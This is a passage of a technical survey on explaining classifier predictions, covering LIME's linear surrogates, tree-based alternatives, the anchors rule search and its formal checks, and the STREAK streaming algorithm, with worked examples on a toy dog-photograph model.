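With a limit of K = 2, Lasso would remove the grass first. A penalty that lowers each weight by 0.20 leaves weights of 0.30 for the head, 0.15 for the body and 0 for the grass. The final least-squares fit restores the head to 0.50 and the body to 0.35, and the intercept rises to 0.1125.

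### Interactions between parts

The linear formula adds 0.15 for grass whatever else is visible, but in the toy model grass adds 0.05 to an empty picture, 0.60 when only the body is visible, −0.10 when only the head is visible, and 0.05 when both are. The weight of 0.15 is the average of these four effects and is not close to any of them. The parts interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on which others are visible, and a sum of separate weights cannot represent this.

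More samples would not help. Three parts allow only eight masks, so thousands of random draws would repeat them in roughly equal numbers and lead to the same weights. Least squares already minimizes the total error, so any change that improved the prediction for body and grass would increase that error. The only remedy is a formula with more terms. Adding a term for body and grass together raises that prediction to 0.625, and terms for all three pairs raise it to 0.75. A further term for all three parts makes it exact, but the formula then has eight numbers to describe eight outputs.

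This matters because people use the weights to predict what the model would do if parts of the input were removed. The software's README recommends subtracting the weights of the removed words from the predicted probability. In its example, a classifier gives a post a 0.58 probability of being about atheism, and "Host" and "NNTP" have weights of 0.14 and 0.11, so removing both should leave 0.33 (the README has 0.31). On the toy photograph, the same method predicts that hiding the head would lower the probability of "dog" from 0.95 to 0.45 and change the label to "not dog". The model actually gives 0.80 and still predicts "dog".

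Interactions can also make a part seem to add more than it does. In *LIMEtree*, Sokol and Flach (2020) examined LIME's explanation of a photograph labelled "Eskimo dog". The two most important segments had weights of about 0.4 and 0.3. Revealing the second segment beside the first raised the label's probability only from 77% to 81%, although the second segment's weight suggests a gain of about 30 percentage points. The two segments were largely interchangeable as evidence, but the average-colour filler may also have affected the result.

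Experiments on larger inputs also indicate that extra model calls do not make up for the linear form. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) explained models on film reviews, two question-answering tasks and captioned images. They compared a sparse linear surrogate fitted with Lasso to boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees and can represent interactions. They used between 2 and 8 times n · log₂ n masks for an input with n parts, or 4,096 to 16,384 calls for a 256-word review, and scored each surrogate on 1,000 new masks. The linear surrogate's R² levelled off as the number of calls grew, while the boosted trees' R² kept rising. On average the trees were about 15% to 25% more faithful.

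Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear explanation if the model is highly non-linear even close to the input. They suggest measuring the fit on the altered inputs and showing it to the user, and the software returns an R². A low R² is a useful warning, but a surrogate with a high R² can still be wrong on some masks. The toy surrogate has an R² of 0.84 and is off by 0.26 on one of eight masks.

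### What LIME computes on images

Garreau and Mardaoui analysed the image version of LIME mathematically, to check whether its weights make sense for models simple enough to understand. They first prove that the weights settle down as the number of altered images n grows. Let d be the number of superpixels, M a bound on the size of the model's outputs, and ν the kernel width in the software's formula. The weights lie within a distance ε of a fixed limit, with probability at least 1 − η, once n exceeds a constant times

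max(M, M²) · ε⁻² · d⁷ · e^(4/ν²) · log(8d/η)

At the default width of 0.25, the factor e^(4/ν²) alone is about 6 × 10²⁷, while the software draws 1,000 images. The theorem therefore shows that a limit exists but does not guarantee that an ordinary run comes close to it. Garreau and Mardaoui acknowledge that the bound is poor for many superpixels or small widths.

They also derive an exact formula for the limit, which implies that the explanation of a sum of models is the sum of their explanations. For example, if a classifier averages the outputs of ten networks, its LIME weights are the averages of the ten networks' weights, apart from sampling noise and the small effect of the ridge penalty.

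For a model that is itself linear in the pixels, LIME gives a sensible answer. If λ_u is the model's coefficient for pixel u, x_u is the pixel's value and r_u is the value that replaces it, the weight of superpixel j is

Σ λ_u · (x_u − r_u), summed over the pixels u in superpixel j

If a linear model has coefficients 1, 2 and 3 for three pixels with values 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, the superpixel they form gets a weight of 2.8 with a black filler and 0.4 with an average-colour filler. The kernel width does not affect these weights, because a linear model has the same coefficients at every distance from the image.

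The shape detector in the previous section is a much harder case for a linear surrogate. When the shape covers four superpixels, the surrogate gives each a weight of 1/8 and predicts only 0.31 for the intact image, although the model returns 1. Each superpixel's weight depends on how many superpixels the shape touches, not on how much of the shape that superpixel contains, so a shape that extends slightly into a second superpixel gives both a weight of about 1/2.

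Most networks are neither linear nor simple detectors, but a smooth one may be roughly linear between the original image and the filler. Garreau and Mardaoui used this idea to connect LIME with integrated gradients, an explanation method that requires access to the model's gradients. A single gradient taken at the original image can be close to zero when the network is very confident. Integrated gradients instead average the slope along a straight path on which the whole image gradually fades into the filler, then multiply by the total change in each pixel. Adding the results within each superpixel gives an approximation to LIME's weight:

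β_j ≈ Σ (x_u − r_u) · ḡ_u, summed over the pixels u in superpixel j

where ḡ_u is the average slope for pixel u. This is the formula for linear models with the average slope in place of the coefficient.

The test of this approximation used 1,000 small images from CIFAR-10 and 1,000 photographs from an ImageNet competition. For each image, the Jaccard coefficient measured the overlap between the five superpixels with the highest weights under LIME and the five with the highest weights under summed integrated gradients. Two random choices of five superpixels from 60 would score about 0.05.

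| Network | Images | Overlap of top five |
|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | CIFAR-10 | 0.99 |
| 4 layers | CIFAR-10 | 0.81 |
| 8 layers | CIFAR-10 | 0.75 |
| 12 layers | CIFAR-10 | 0.71 |
| MobileNetV2 | ImageNet | 0.43 |
| DenseNet121 | ImageNet | 0.42 |
| InceptionV3 | ImageNet | 0.35 |

LIME and integrated gradients give nearly the same explanations for the one-layer network, which was only 35% accurate. For InceptionV3, a score of 0.35 corresponds to two or three shared superpixels out of five, and the weights differed considerably. The link between the methods does not hold for models that are not smooth. A random forest's output changes in steps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Integrated gradients therefore give every superpixel a weight of zero, while LIME can still detect the steps.

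Where the approximation holds, 20 gradient computations replace 1,000 calls to the network. But agreement between the two methods is weak evidence that either describes the network accurately, since both use a linear formula and the same filler.

### Replacing the linear surrogate

LIME's objective allows any family of simple models, and many researchers have replaced the linear one. Knab and colleagues list variants that use decision trees, random forests, quadratic formulas, splines and logic programs. They warn that about half of the LIME variants they surveyed have no public code and that many papers compare a new variant only with standard LIME.

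The toy model shows how a tree can represent an interaction. A tree that splits first on the head and then on the body has four leaves, and each leaf predicts the average output of its two masks. Its R² is 0.80, slightly below the linear surrogate's. One more split, on grass when the head is hidden and the body is visible, raises R² to 0.99:

- head hidden, body hidden: 0.075
- head hidden, body visible, grass hidden: 0.20
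- head hidden, body visible, grass visible: 0.80
- head visible, body hidden: 0.65
- head visible, body visible: 0.925

Sokol and Flach use such trees in LIMEtree, with one tree predicting the probabilities of several classes at once. They can also make the tree match the model exactly on one input per leaf by replacing the leaf's average with the model's output for the least-hidden input that reaches it. This "perfect fidelity" does not extend to the leaf's other inputs. In the four-leaf toy tree, the leaf for a hidden head and a visible body would take the value 0.80 from body plus grass. The tree would then also predict 0.80 for the body alone, where the model gives 0.20.

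*Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (Bouyahia and Kalogeratos, 2026) fits an ordinary decision tree to the altered rows of a table and converts it into a small neural network. Each yes-or-no split becomes a gradual transition, and further training adjusts all the splits together to reduce LIME's weighted error. The paper uses this surrogate to explain a neural network with four hidden layers on eight data sets, and measures R² on altered rows.

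| Data set | Linear | Decision tree | Neural decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast Cancer | 0.527 | 0.686 | 0.785 |
| Iris | 0.554 | 0.777 | 0.860 |
| Wine | 0.321 | 0.395 | 0.518 |
| Digits | 0.243 | 0.440 | 0.577 |
| Covertype | 0.362 | 0.556 | 0.632 |
| California Housing | 0.297 | 0.890 | 0.960 |
| Diabetes | 0.886 | 0.562 | 0.920 |
| Ames Housing | 0.865 | 0.506 | 0.713 |

The average R² is 0.51 for the linear surrogate, 0.60 for the decision tree and 0.75 for the neural decision tree. On California Housing, an ordinary decision tree achieves most of the neural tree's gain over the linear surrogate. On Ames Housing, the linear surrogate fits best, so a more flexible surrogate does not always fit better. The neural trees' explanations also vary more between runs on most of the data sets.

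Some variants change both the sampling and the surrogate, which makes it harder to tell which change helped. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (Shrestha, Dubey and Liu, 2025) includes a comparison that separates the two. Its method, HF-LIME, draws altered rows from a ball around the original row and fits a spline, a formula made of straight segments whose slope can change at chosen values. An earlier method, LEMON, samples the same way but fits a linear surrogate. Across five data sets, three kinds of model and six kernel widths, LEMON's typical error was 47% lower than LIME's, and HF-LIME's was 65% lower. Better sampling therefore accounts for most of the improvement, and the spline reduced LEMON's remaining error by about a third. The test rows came from the same kind of ball that LEMON and HF-LIME sample from, which probably favours both over LIME.

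This result applies to numeric columns and would not carry over directly to masks. A spline's curve can help when a column takes many values, but each part in a mask is either visible or hidden, and a straight line can always pass through two points. On masks, a spline could improve on a linear surrogate only through terms that combine several parts.

A more faithful surrogate is also harder to read. Butler and colleagues needed about 200 terms to preserve the accuracy of their boosted trees, many of them for combinations of parts. Shrestha and colleagues add up the spline's terms to give a contribution for each column or combination of columns, and Bouyahia and Kalogeratos can reduce a neural tree to one weight per column. A list with one weight per column again cannot show interactions, and the high R² applies to the full surrogate, not to the list. The alternative is to report the path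 that an input takes through a tree. For the whole dog photograph, the five-leaf tree gives "head visible and body visible: 0.925", a rule that does not include the grass.

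## How anchors searches for a sufficient rule

A path through a tree can include conditions that the prediction does not need. *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (Marques-Silva, 2023) describes a small decision tree in which one path tests five features, although two of them are enough to determine the prediction. For the dog photograph, the surrogate's path requires both the head and the body, but the opaque model predicts "dog" whenever the head is visible. The anchors method tests candidate rules directly on the opaque model instead of using a surrogate.

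### What counts as an anchor

A rule A is a set of conditions, and A(z) = 1 if the input z meets all of them. The method draws altered inputs at random from a perturbation distribution D, for example copies of a sentence with some words replaced. D(z | A) is the same distribution restricted to altered inputs that satisfy A. Ribeiro and colleagues define the precision of a rule as

prec(A) = E[1 if f(z) = f(x), otherwise 0], with z drawn from D(z | A)

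The precision of a rule A, written prec(A), is the share of inputs satisfying A to which the opaque model f gives the same label as the original input x. The rule is an anchor for x if A(x) = 1 and prec(A) ≥ τ, where τ is a threshold close to 1.

One example in the anchors paper is a system that answers questions about pictures. The system answered "dog" when given a photograph of a dog and the question "What animal is featured in this picture?" The anchor was the single word "What". The system also answered "dog" to a question about which floor was in the picture and to one about a toenail in a flowchart, so the word "animal" had little to do with its answer.

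An explainer that can only call f has to estimate precision from a sample, so the requirement becomes

P(prec(A) ≥ τ) ≥ 1 − δ

A rule's precision is a fixed number, and the probability refers to the random samples used to estimate it. With δ = 0.05, a rule whose precision is below τ should pass the check at most 5% of the time.

Precision alone is easy to achieve. A rule that lists every part of x has a precision of 1 but applies to almost nothing else. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore look for the anchor with the greatest coverage, which they define as the probability that an input drawn from D satisfies the rule:

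maximise cov(A) = E[A(z)] over all rules A with P(prec(A) ≥ τ) ≥ 1 − δ

### The search

There are as many possible rules as masks, far too many to test them all. The simplest version of the search starts from the empty rule, which every input satisfies, and adds one condition at a time. In each round it tries every possible extension and keeps the most precise one, and it stops when the rule qualifies as an anchor.

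Comparing the extensions is a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler who must find the best of several slot machines. Each candidate rule corresponds to a machine. To sample a rule, the method draws an altered input that satisfies it and calls the opaque model. The reward is 1 if the label stays the same and 0 otherwise. Giving every candidate the same number of samples would waste calls on clearly poor rules.

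Ribeiro and colleagues use an existing algorithm called KL-LUCB, which concentrates samples on the rules that are closest to having the highest precision. It keeps an estimate of each rule's precision, with a lower and an upper confidence bound. At each step it picks the rule with the highest estimate (A) and, among the others, the rule with the highest upper bound (B), and draws one more sample for each. It stops and chooses A when B's upper bound is no more than a tolerance ε above A's lower bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, A's precision is within ε of the best candidate's. For example, if A's bounds are 0.84 and 0.94, B's upper bound is 0.92 and ε is 0.1, the algorithm stops because the gap between 0.84 and 0.92 is only 0.08.

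Keeping only one rule has a drawback, because the search cannot undo a poor early choice. The full method is a beam search, which keeps B rules at once:

1. Start with the empty rule.
2. Extend each current rule by one condition that is true of x, in every possible way. Drop any extension whose coverage is no higher than that of the best anchor so far.
3. Use KL-LUCB to choose the B candidates with the highest precision.
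4. For each of these, draw more samples until the lower bound is above τ, which makes the rule an anchor, or the upper bound is below τ.
5. Store the anchor with the highest coverage and return to step 2. Stop when no candidates remain.

Step 2 loses nothing, because adding a condition can never increase coverage. As a rough guide to step 4, a rule with a true precision of 0.95 would pass 59 tests in a row just under 5% of the time. A rule with no failures therefore needs at least 59 samples, and more in practice, because the bounds must allow for many candidates and repeated checks.

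Ribeiro and colleagues set τ = 0.95, B = 10, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, and did not study how these choices affect the results. The tolerance ε is generous because it lets the search keep a candidate whose precision is almost 0.1 below that of one it drops, although the separate check against τ still applies to whatever the search returns. The search always ends, because the rule that lists every part of x is an anchor. It can be slow when two candidates are almost equally precise, and later work such as *MAnchors* (2025) speeds it up by reusing earlier rules.

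### Anchors on the toy model

Suppose the method hides each unfixed part of the dog photograph with probability 1/2. All eight masks are then equally likely, and a rule's precision is the share of its masks for which the model predicts "dog".

| Rule | Masks that satisfy it | Predicted "dog" | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty rule | 8 | 5 | 0.625 | 1 |
| Head visible | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.5 |
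| Body visible | 4 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Grass visible | 4 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Body and grass visible | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.25 |

In the first round, "head visible" passes the threshold with a coverage of 0.5. All rules with two conditions have a coverage of 0.25, so the search drops them without testing them and returns "head visible".

This answer is correct but incomplete, because body and grass together also guarantee "dog" and the user never sees this second rule. An anchor is a sufficient condition but need not be a necessary one, so a user would be wrong to conclude from this anchor that the model can't predict "dog" without the head.

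The result also depends on how often the method hides parts, even when the opaque model stays the same. If the method hid each part with probability 0.2, "body visible" would fail only when the head and the grass were both hidden, which happens 4% of the time. Its precision would be 0.96, and "grass visible" would have the same precision. All three single-part rules would then be anchors with the same coverage of 0.8, and the method could return "grass visible" as the explanation for "dog".

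### What the guarantee covers

The 95% therefore refers to inputs drawn from the perturbation distribution. Among real inputs that satisfy the rule, the share that get the same label can differ, even when D comes from real data. In a table, the drawn values can clash with the fixed ones. To test "relationship = husband" in census data, the method would write "husband" into rows that describe women. The precision on this mixture could be higher or lower than for actual husbands.

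The software can also use a different distribution from the published one. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2023), in *A Sea of Words*, examined the released code for text. By default, it replaces each unfixed word, with probability 1/2, with a placeholder for an unknown word instead of a similar word. The altered texts are mostly meaningless, and for models that only count words the effect is the same as deletion. The code also looks for the shortest anchor instead of the one with the greatest coverage, because coverage takes a lot of computation and users often have no collection of texts to compute it from. Shorter rules tend to have higher coverage, but a rule with one rare word can apply to fewer texts than a rule with two common words.

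### Which words end up in a text anchor

Lopardo and colleagues analysed an idealised version of this code that checks every possible rule. It keeps the rules with a precision of at least 0.95 and selects the shortest. If several are equally short, it selects the most precise of them. They applied it to classifiers that use TF-IDF, which multiplies the number of times a word occurs in a text by a weight that is larger for rarer words.

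They prove that this version never includes a word the classifier ignores, although the released code sometimes does. The reverse does not hold, because a word that the classifier requires can be missing from the anchor. Suppose a classifier calls a review positive if it contains both "very" and "good", and a review has "good" once and "very" m times. If the rule fixes only "good", it fails when all m copies of "very" disappear, so its precision is

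1 − 1/2^m

This is 0.9375 for four copies and about 0.969 for five. At five copies, "good" alone passes the threshold, so it replaces the longer rule of "very" and "good". The released code behaved this way over 100 runs, with some variation. LIME's sampling avoids this problem because it removes all copies of a word together.

For linear classifiers, the anchor is more predictable. Each occurrence of word j adds λ_j · v_j to the score, where λ_j is the classifier's coefficient and v_j is the word's rarity weight. An occurrence contributes this full amount if it is fixed and half of it on average if it is not. Fixing the words with the largest positive contributions therefore raises the precision fastest. Lopardo and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, the search adds words in this order until the rule reaches the required precision.

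Their proof approximates the precision with a bell curve. The proven upper bound on the error is at least 7.15/√d for a text with d distinct words, or about 0.7 for 100 distinct words, which is too loose to be useful. They report that the approximation fits very well in practice, even for short texts.

They also tested the prediction by running the released code on logistic classifiers for three sets of reviews. The table gives the average Jaccard overlap between the anchor and the same number of top-ranked words.

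| Positive reviews | Restaurants | Yelp | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.69 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| Classifier's confidence below 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.45 |
| Classifier's confidence below 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.59 |

The overlap is lowest when the set includes confident predictions. Such a prediction stays the same even when many words are removed, so many short rules pass the threshold, and the code picks one of them more or less at random. The words in an anchor for a confident prediction are therefore weak evidence about which words influence the classifier most.

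Neural networks showed a similar pattern when the researchers ranked words by gradient multiplied by rarity weight. For a ten-layer network on IMDB reviews, the overlap was 0.55 for all positive reviews and 0.81 for those with confidence below 0.75. On uncertain predictions, anchors tend to select the words the network is most sensitive to, much as a gradient explanation would.

### Long rules and conflicting rules

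Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge a different problem with uncertain predictions. If an input lies close to the model's decision boundary, almost any change can flip the label, so only a long rule will hold. In their example, a model gives a 57% probability that a married blue-collar worker earns more than $50,000. The anchor has nine conditions, although the data has only twelve columns. This long anchor shows that the prediction is fragile, but it applies to very few other people. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that LIME's weights may be more useful in such cases, though users may still apply them too widely.

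They also note that two anchors with different predictions can apply to the same input. They consider this unlikely because each rule has high precision, and suggest alerting the user and perhaps raising τ if it happens. A short calculation supports them. Every input in the overlap is an exception to at least one of the two rules. If both rules have a precision of 0.95 over the same population, the overlap can make up at most

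0.05 · (cov(A₁) + cov(A₂))

of that population. Two rules that each cover 10% of inputs could overlap on at most 1%. The limit does not strictly apply to anchors in practice, because the method tests each rule on its own set of altered inputs.

### Checking anchors with formal methods

Sampling can miss exceptions, as *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (2026) notes about its own adapted version of anchors. That version tests each candidate on, for example, 500 altered inputs. Even if all 500 keep the label, the true failure rate could be as high as 0.6% at 95% confidence.

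With access to a model's internals, researchers can check a rule exactly. They translate the model into logical formulas and ask an automated solver whether the following statement is true:

for every possible input z, if A(z) = 1 then f(z) = f(x)

If a rule does not guarantee its label, the solver returns an input that satisfies the rule but gets a different label. *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2019) gives the example of a model that sorts animals into classes. The model labels a pit viper a reptile, and the anchor is that the animal has no hair, gives no milk, and has no teeth or fins. A toad in the same data set meets all four conditions, but the model labels it an amphibian. A rule that holds without exception needs six conditions, including that the animal has a tail and no legs.

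They then checked anchors for boosted trees on five data sets. For each anchor that had an exception, they built a rule with none, and they removed any unnecessary conditions from the anchors.

| Data set | Anchors with at least one exception | Average conditions in the anchor | Average conditions after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 80.5% | 2.8 | 4.2 |
| Lending (bad loans) | 3.0% | 1.3 | 1.4 |
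| Recidivism (re-arrest) | 99.4% | 3.3 | 6.0 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 84.4% | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| German (credit risk) | 99.7% | 2.2 | 9.0 |

The lending data is the outlier, probably because a single column, the FICO score, determines many of the predictions. On the German data, a rule without exceptions needs about nine conditions on average, which makes it much harder to read than an anchor with two.

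An anchor fails this test if it has even one exception among all possible inputs, so these percentages do not show that anchors miss their 95% target. Marques-Silva justifies the strict test by citing Ribeiro and colleagues' informal description of anchors, in which changes to the other features do not matter. But the formal definition in their paper allows exceptions, so the share of exceptions is a fairer measure than whether one exists.

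Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues estimated that share in *Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting*. They used binarized neural networks, whose weights and activations are all −1 or 1, so that a logical formula could represent the whole network. An approximate counting algorithm then estimated how many of the inputs satisfying each anchor keep the label. For 300 inputs from each of three data sets, the anchors software reported an average precision above 0.99. Over all combinations of feature values, the actual precision was lower by an average of 0.34 on the adult data, 0.25 on recidivism and 0.13 on lending. When the researchers counted only inputs that matched the original on at least half of the remaining features, the gaps were 0.20, 0.21 and 0.08.

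On the adult data, anchors with a reported precision of 0.99 held for only about 65% of all possible inputs. Much of this gap may arise because the anchors software draws its values from real rows, whereas the count gives equal weight to every combination, including many that never occur.

Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022), in *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True*, tested how much impossible combinations of feature values contribute to anchors' exceptions. From each data set, they extracted rules that no training row breaks, such as "if the relationship is husband, the person is married". When checking an anchor for exceptions, they ignored any that broke these rules. Across 62 versions of 24 public data sets, the share of anchors without exceptions rose sharply.

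| Model | All combinations allowed | Impossible combinations excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Decision lists | 24.0% | 73.9% |
| Boosted trees | 13.9% | 73.0% |
| Binarized neural networks | 6.6% | 70.1% |

Most of the failures in the strict test therefore depended on inputs that appear impossible given the data. The higher figures may be somewhat inflated, because a real row could easily break one of the nearly 2,000 rules extracted per data set, even though each rule held for about 99% of test rows on average. Even so, more than a quarter of the anchors had an exception that broke none of the rules.

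Another way to exclude implausible inputs is to allow only small changes to the original. In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025) apply this narrower test to neural networks and report that sampling-based methods such as anchors still fail it in most cases. Their own method proves that its rules hold, but doing so for a neural network is NP-complete, so the computation required grows quickly with the network's size. They reduce this computation by merging neurons that behave alike into a smaller network, built so that any rule proved for it also holds for the original.

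Even a proof that a rule has no exceptions would reveal little about the model outside the rule's region. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, ask how much an explanation narrows down what the model could be. They call an explanation informative if the models that agree with the observed prediction and would also give the same explanation are less complex, as a group, than all the models that agree with the prediction. They measure a group's complexity by how well its models can fit random labels. They prove that anchors are informative about shallow decision trees but not about trees of unlimited depth. Intuitively, a deep enough tree can satisfy a 95% rule and still give arbitrary labels at any finite number of points, by carving out a tiny region around each.

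This measure does not account for how often the label holds on average over the perturbation distribution, which anchors do provide. For users who want to know more, Günther and colleagues suggest that developers publish facts about the model alongside its explanations, such as a limit on its complexity. Users can then infer more from the same anchor, because fewer models could have produced it.

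## How STREAK selects a small set of parts

STREAK looks for the set S of at most k superpixels that gets the highest probability f(S) when the image shows only those superpixels, whereas an anchor has to hold while the rest of the input varies. With 30 superpixels and k = 5, there are 174,437 candidate sets, too many to try when each needs a call to the model.

Elenberg and colleagues designed STREAK for streams of data too large to fit in memory, so the algorithm must keep each item when it arrives or discard it for good. A photograph with 30 superpixels fits in memory easily, but STREAK is still appealing for explaining images because a single pass over the superpixels requires fewer calls to the network.

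### One pass with a threshold

The core of STREAK is a routine called Threshold Greedy. Besides k, it takes a target score τ.

1. Start with an empty set S.
2. Take the next part u and compute its gain, f(u | S) = f(S ∪ {u}) − f(S). This is the change in the label's probability when u becomes visible alongside the parts in S.
3. Add u to S if S has fewer than k parts and the gain is at least τ/k. Otherwise discard u.
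4. Repeat until no parts are left, then return S.

If the set fills up, each of its k parts added at least τ/k, so the set's score is at least τ. A target τ that is too high excludes almost every part, while one that is too low lets the set fill up with the first parts that help a little, leaving no room for better parts that arrive later.

A good target depends on the score of the best possible set, which nobody knows in advance. STREAK therefore runs many copies of the routine on the same stream with different targets. The targets are powers of 1 − ε, where ε is a number between 0 and 1 that the user chooses, and they lie between

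(1 − ε) · m/(9k²) and m · k

where m is the highest score of any single part so far. Whenever m rises, STREAK opens copies with higher targets and closes those with the lowest. A new copy has missed the earlier parts, but none of them would have reached its threshold. At the end, STREAK returns the best set from all the copies, or the best single part if that scores higher.

A smaller ε gives a finer grid of targets. For k = 5, STREAK needs at most 68 copies when ε is 0.1 and at most 7 when ε is 0.75.

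Ras and colleagues describe STREAK as adding, at each step, the superpixel that raises the probability most. That is ordinary greedy selection, which compares all the remaining parts before each choice. STREAK instead evaluates each part when it arrives, without information about later parts, so its result can depend on the order in which they arrive.

### STREAK on the toy model

For the dog photograph with k = 2, the best set is the head and the body, which scores 0.90. Ordinary greedy selection finds this set whatever order the parts come in. It takes the head first (0.70), then adds the body (0.90) rather than the grass (0.60).

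Suppose STREAK runs with ε = 0.5. The table shows what its copies hold at the end for two orders of arrival.

| Target τ | Gain required | Order H, G, B | Order B, G, H |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | H (0.70) | H (0.70) |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | H (0.70) | H (0.70) |
| 0.25 | 0.125 | H, B (0.90) | B, G (0.80) |
| 0.125 and below | 0.0625 and below | H, B (0.90) | B, G (0.80) |

If the parts arrive in the order H, G, B, every copy accepts the head and rejects the grass, because adding the grass would lower the probability by 0.10. The body then adds 0.20, which is enough for the copies with lower targets to accept it, and STREAK returns the head and the body.

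When the parts arrive in the order B, G, H, the copies with lower targets accept the body, because its gain of 0.15 is enough. They then accept the grass, which adds 0.60, and are full before the head arrives. STREAK returns the body and the grass, with a value of 0.80. A finer grid of targets would not help, because any copy that accepts the body also accepts the grass.

With the other four orders, STREAK selects the head and the body. The average score over all six orders is 0.88, close to the best possible 0.90. But a user who ran STREAK once and got the unlucky order would receive an explanation of "dog" that leaves out the head.

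### The guarantee

Elenberg and colleagues prove a lower limit on STREAK's average score for a class of scoring functions that includes the submodular ones. A function is submodular if it has diminishing returns, meaning that a part never adds more to a larger set than to a smaller set inside it. Weak submodularity relaxes this condition and measures how far a function falls short of it. For a score that never falls when parts are added, the measure is

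γ = the smallest value of [Σ f(j | L) over the parts j in S but not in L] / f(S | L)

over all sets L and S for which L, and the rest of S outside L, each have at most k parts. The numerator adds up what each new part would contribute to L separately, and the denominator is what the new parts contribute together. Diminishing returns imply a γ of 1. A γ near 0 means that some parts are worth little alone and a lot together. In the toy model, the body and the grass add 0.15 and 0.05 to an empty picture separately but 0.75 together, a ratio of 0.27.

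If the parts arrive in random order, STREAK's expected score is at least R times the best possible score, where

R = (1 − ε) · (γ/2) · (3 − e^(−γ/2) − 2√(2 − e^(−γ/2)))

The proof uses the copy whose target is closest to a certain fraction of the best score. If that copy's set reaches its target, the target is the guaranteed score. Otherwise, the set never filled up, so the copy rejected parts only because their gains were too small. When parts arrive in random order, the next member of the best set to arrive is equally likely to be any of those still to come. Weak submodularity then implies that these members' average gain is large while the copy's score is low, so the copy must have accepted some of them.

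STREAK does not need the value of γ, which is hard to compute and can change drastically when a single item is added. The guarantee is very weak. Even at γ = 1, R is only about 0.016 before the factor of 1 − ε. If the best five superpixels gave a probability of 0.90, the theorem would guarantee an average of only about 0.015. Elenberg and colleagues call their bounds "nontrivial but somewhat loose". When the function is submodular, STREAK does the same computation as an earlier streaming algorithm that has a better proven guarantee, so they attribute the gap between the two guarantees to their analysis.

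The same proof shows that the best single part always scores at least γ/k times as much as the best set of k parts, which is a more useful bound for short explanations. With k = 5 and γ = 1, this is 0.2, about twelve times the theorem's figure, and it holds whatever order the parts are processed in. The theorem gives a higher bound only for sets of more than about 60 parts.

A user can also judge a result without any theorem. The user knows the returned set's score from STREAK's calls, and since scores are probabilities, no set can score above 1. A set that scores 0.80 is therefore at least 80% as good as the best set, for any model.

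### Why the order must be random

The guarantee fails if the items can arrive in the worst possible order, and Elenberg and colleagues prove that no other streaming algorithm could do better. Their example has k items of type u, k items of type v and a very large number of dummies that never affect the score. The score of a set is

min(2 · (number of u items) + 1, 2 · (number of v items))

All 2k useful items together score 2k. A set with no v items scores 0, and a set with no u items scores at most 1. Adding items never lowers the score, and the function's γ is at least 0.5.

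Suppose the u items and the dummies arrive first, and the v items last. Every set scores 0 until the first v item appears, so until then no algorithm can tell a u item from a dummy. An algorithm whose memory is small compared with the stream has to discard most of what it has seen. If the order is badly chosen, it discards most of the u items, so their v partners arrive too late to be paired with them. For any fixed fraction of the best score, however small, the algorithm cannot reach that fraction when k is large enough.

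The result depends on seeing each item only once, but this limit matters little for explaining an image. The explainer can shuffle the superpixels itself, as Elenberg and colleagues did, and could go through them again if the first pass went badly.

### Image scores break the theorem's conditions

The random order is easy to arrange, but the conditions on the score are harder to meet. Elenberg and colleagues write that the image score "is neither monotone nor submodular in general". A score is monotone if adding a part never lowers it, and their definition of weak submodularity requires this. The theorem therefore does not cover explaining image classifiers, which is the use papers on explainability cite STREAK for.

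The toy model fails in both respects, because the grass lowers the head's score and adds more to the body than to an empty picture. The proof needs monotonicity so that parts already in the set cannot lower the score of good parts that arrive later. In the toy model, this happens when the grass is already in the set and the head arrives.

The theorem suits the paper's other application much better, where the score is how well a regression fits the data. Adding a variable never makes the best fit worse, and earlier work had shown that the score is weakly submodular under mild assumptions. Elenberg and colleagues chose up to 80 variables from 4,692 candidates to detect phishing websites. They compared STREAK with a local search that starts with the first k variables and swaps in each new one where it helps most. STREAK fitted the data about as well for most settings. With ε = 0.75, it picked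 80 variables in about 5% of the time local search took to pick 40.

STREAK can also be combined with LIME, so that STREAK chooses the superpixels and LIME then fits its usual regression to them. The score is again the fit of a regression, so it is monotone but not necessarily submodular. The resulting explanations looked similar to LIME's and were better in some cases, but the method was about as slow as LIME because it still needs LIME's large sample of altered images.

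The evidence for using STREAK directly on images is a handful of flower photographs. Elenberg and colleagues report that STREAK picked out the flower in each of four pictures, while some versions of LIME did not, and that it ran about ten times faster. In another picture, the network's top prediction was "sunflower" and its second was "rose". All the methods gave similar explanations for "sunflower", but the researchers judged that STREAK found the most rose-like regions for "rose". These are judgements by eye about where the flower is, and they don't show how close STREAK's sets came to the best possible score.

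### Greedy selection after STREAK

Later work mostly returned to comparing all the remaining parts at each step. In *Weakly Submodular Maximization Beyond Cardinality Constraints*, Chen, Feldman and Karbasi (2017) studied a randomised version of this method, residual random greedy. When r places in the set are still free, it finds the r parts with the largest gains and adds one of them at random. On the toy photograph with k = 2, it starts with either the head or the body and always ends with both.

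Their guarantee also covers more complicated limits than a maximum number of parts, such as at most one frame from every 25 seconds of a video. The table compares the minimum share of the best score that each of three algorithms is proven to reach. The figures are all for monotone functions and leave out STREAK's factor of 1 − ε.

| γ | Ordinary greedy, 1 − e^(−γ) | Residual random greedy, (1 + 1/γ)^(−2) | STREAK |
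|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.25 | 0.016 |
| 0.5 | 0.39 | 0.11 | 0.003 |
| 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.04 | 0.0004 |

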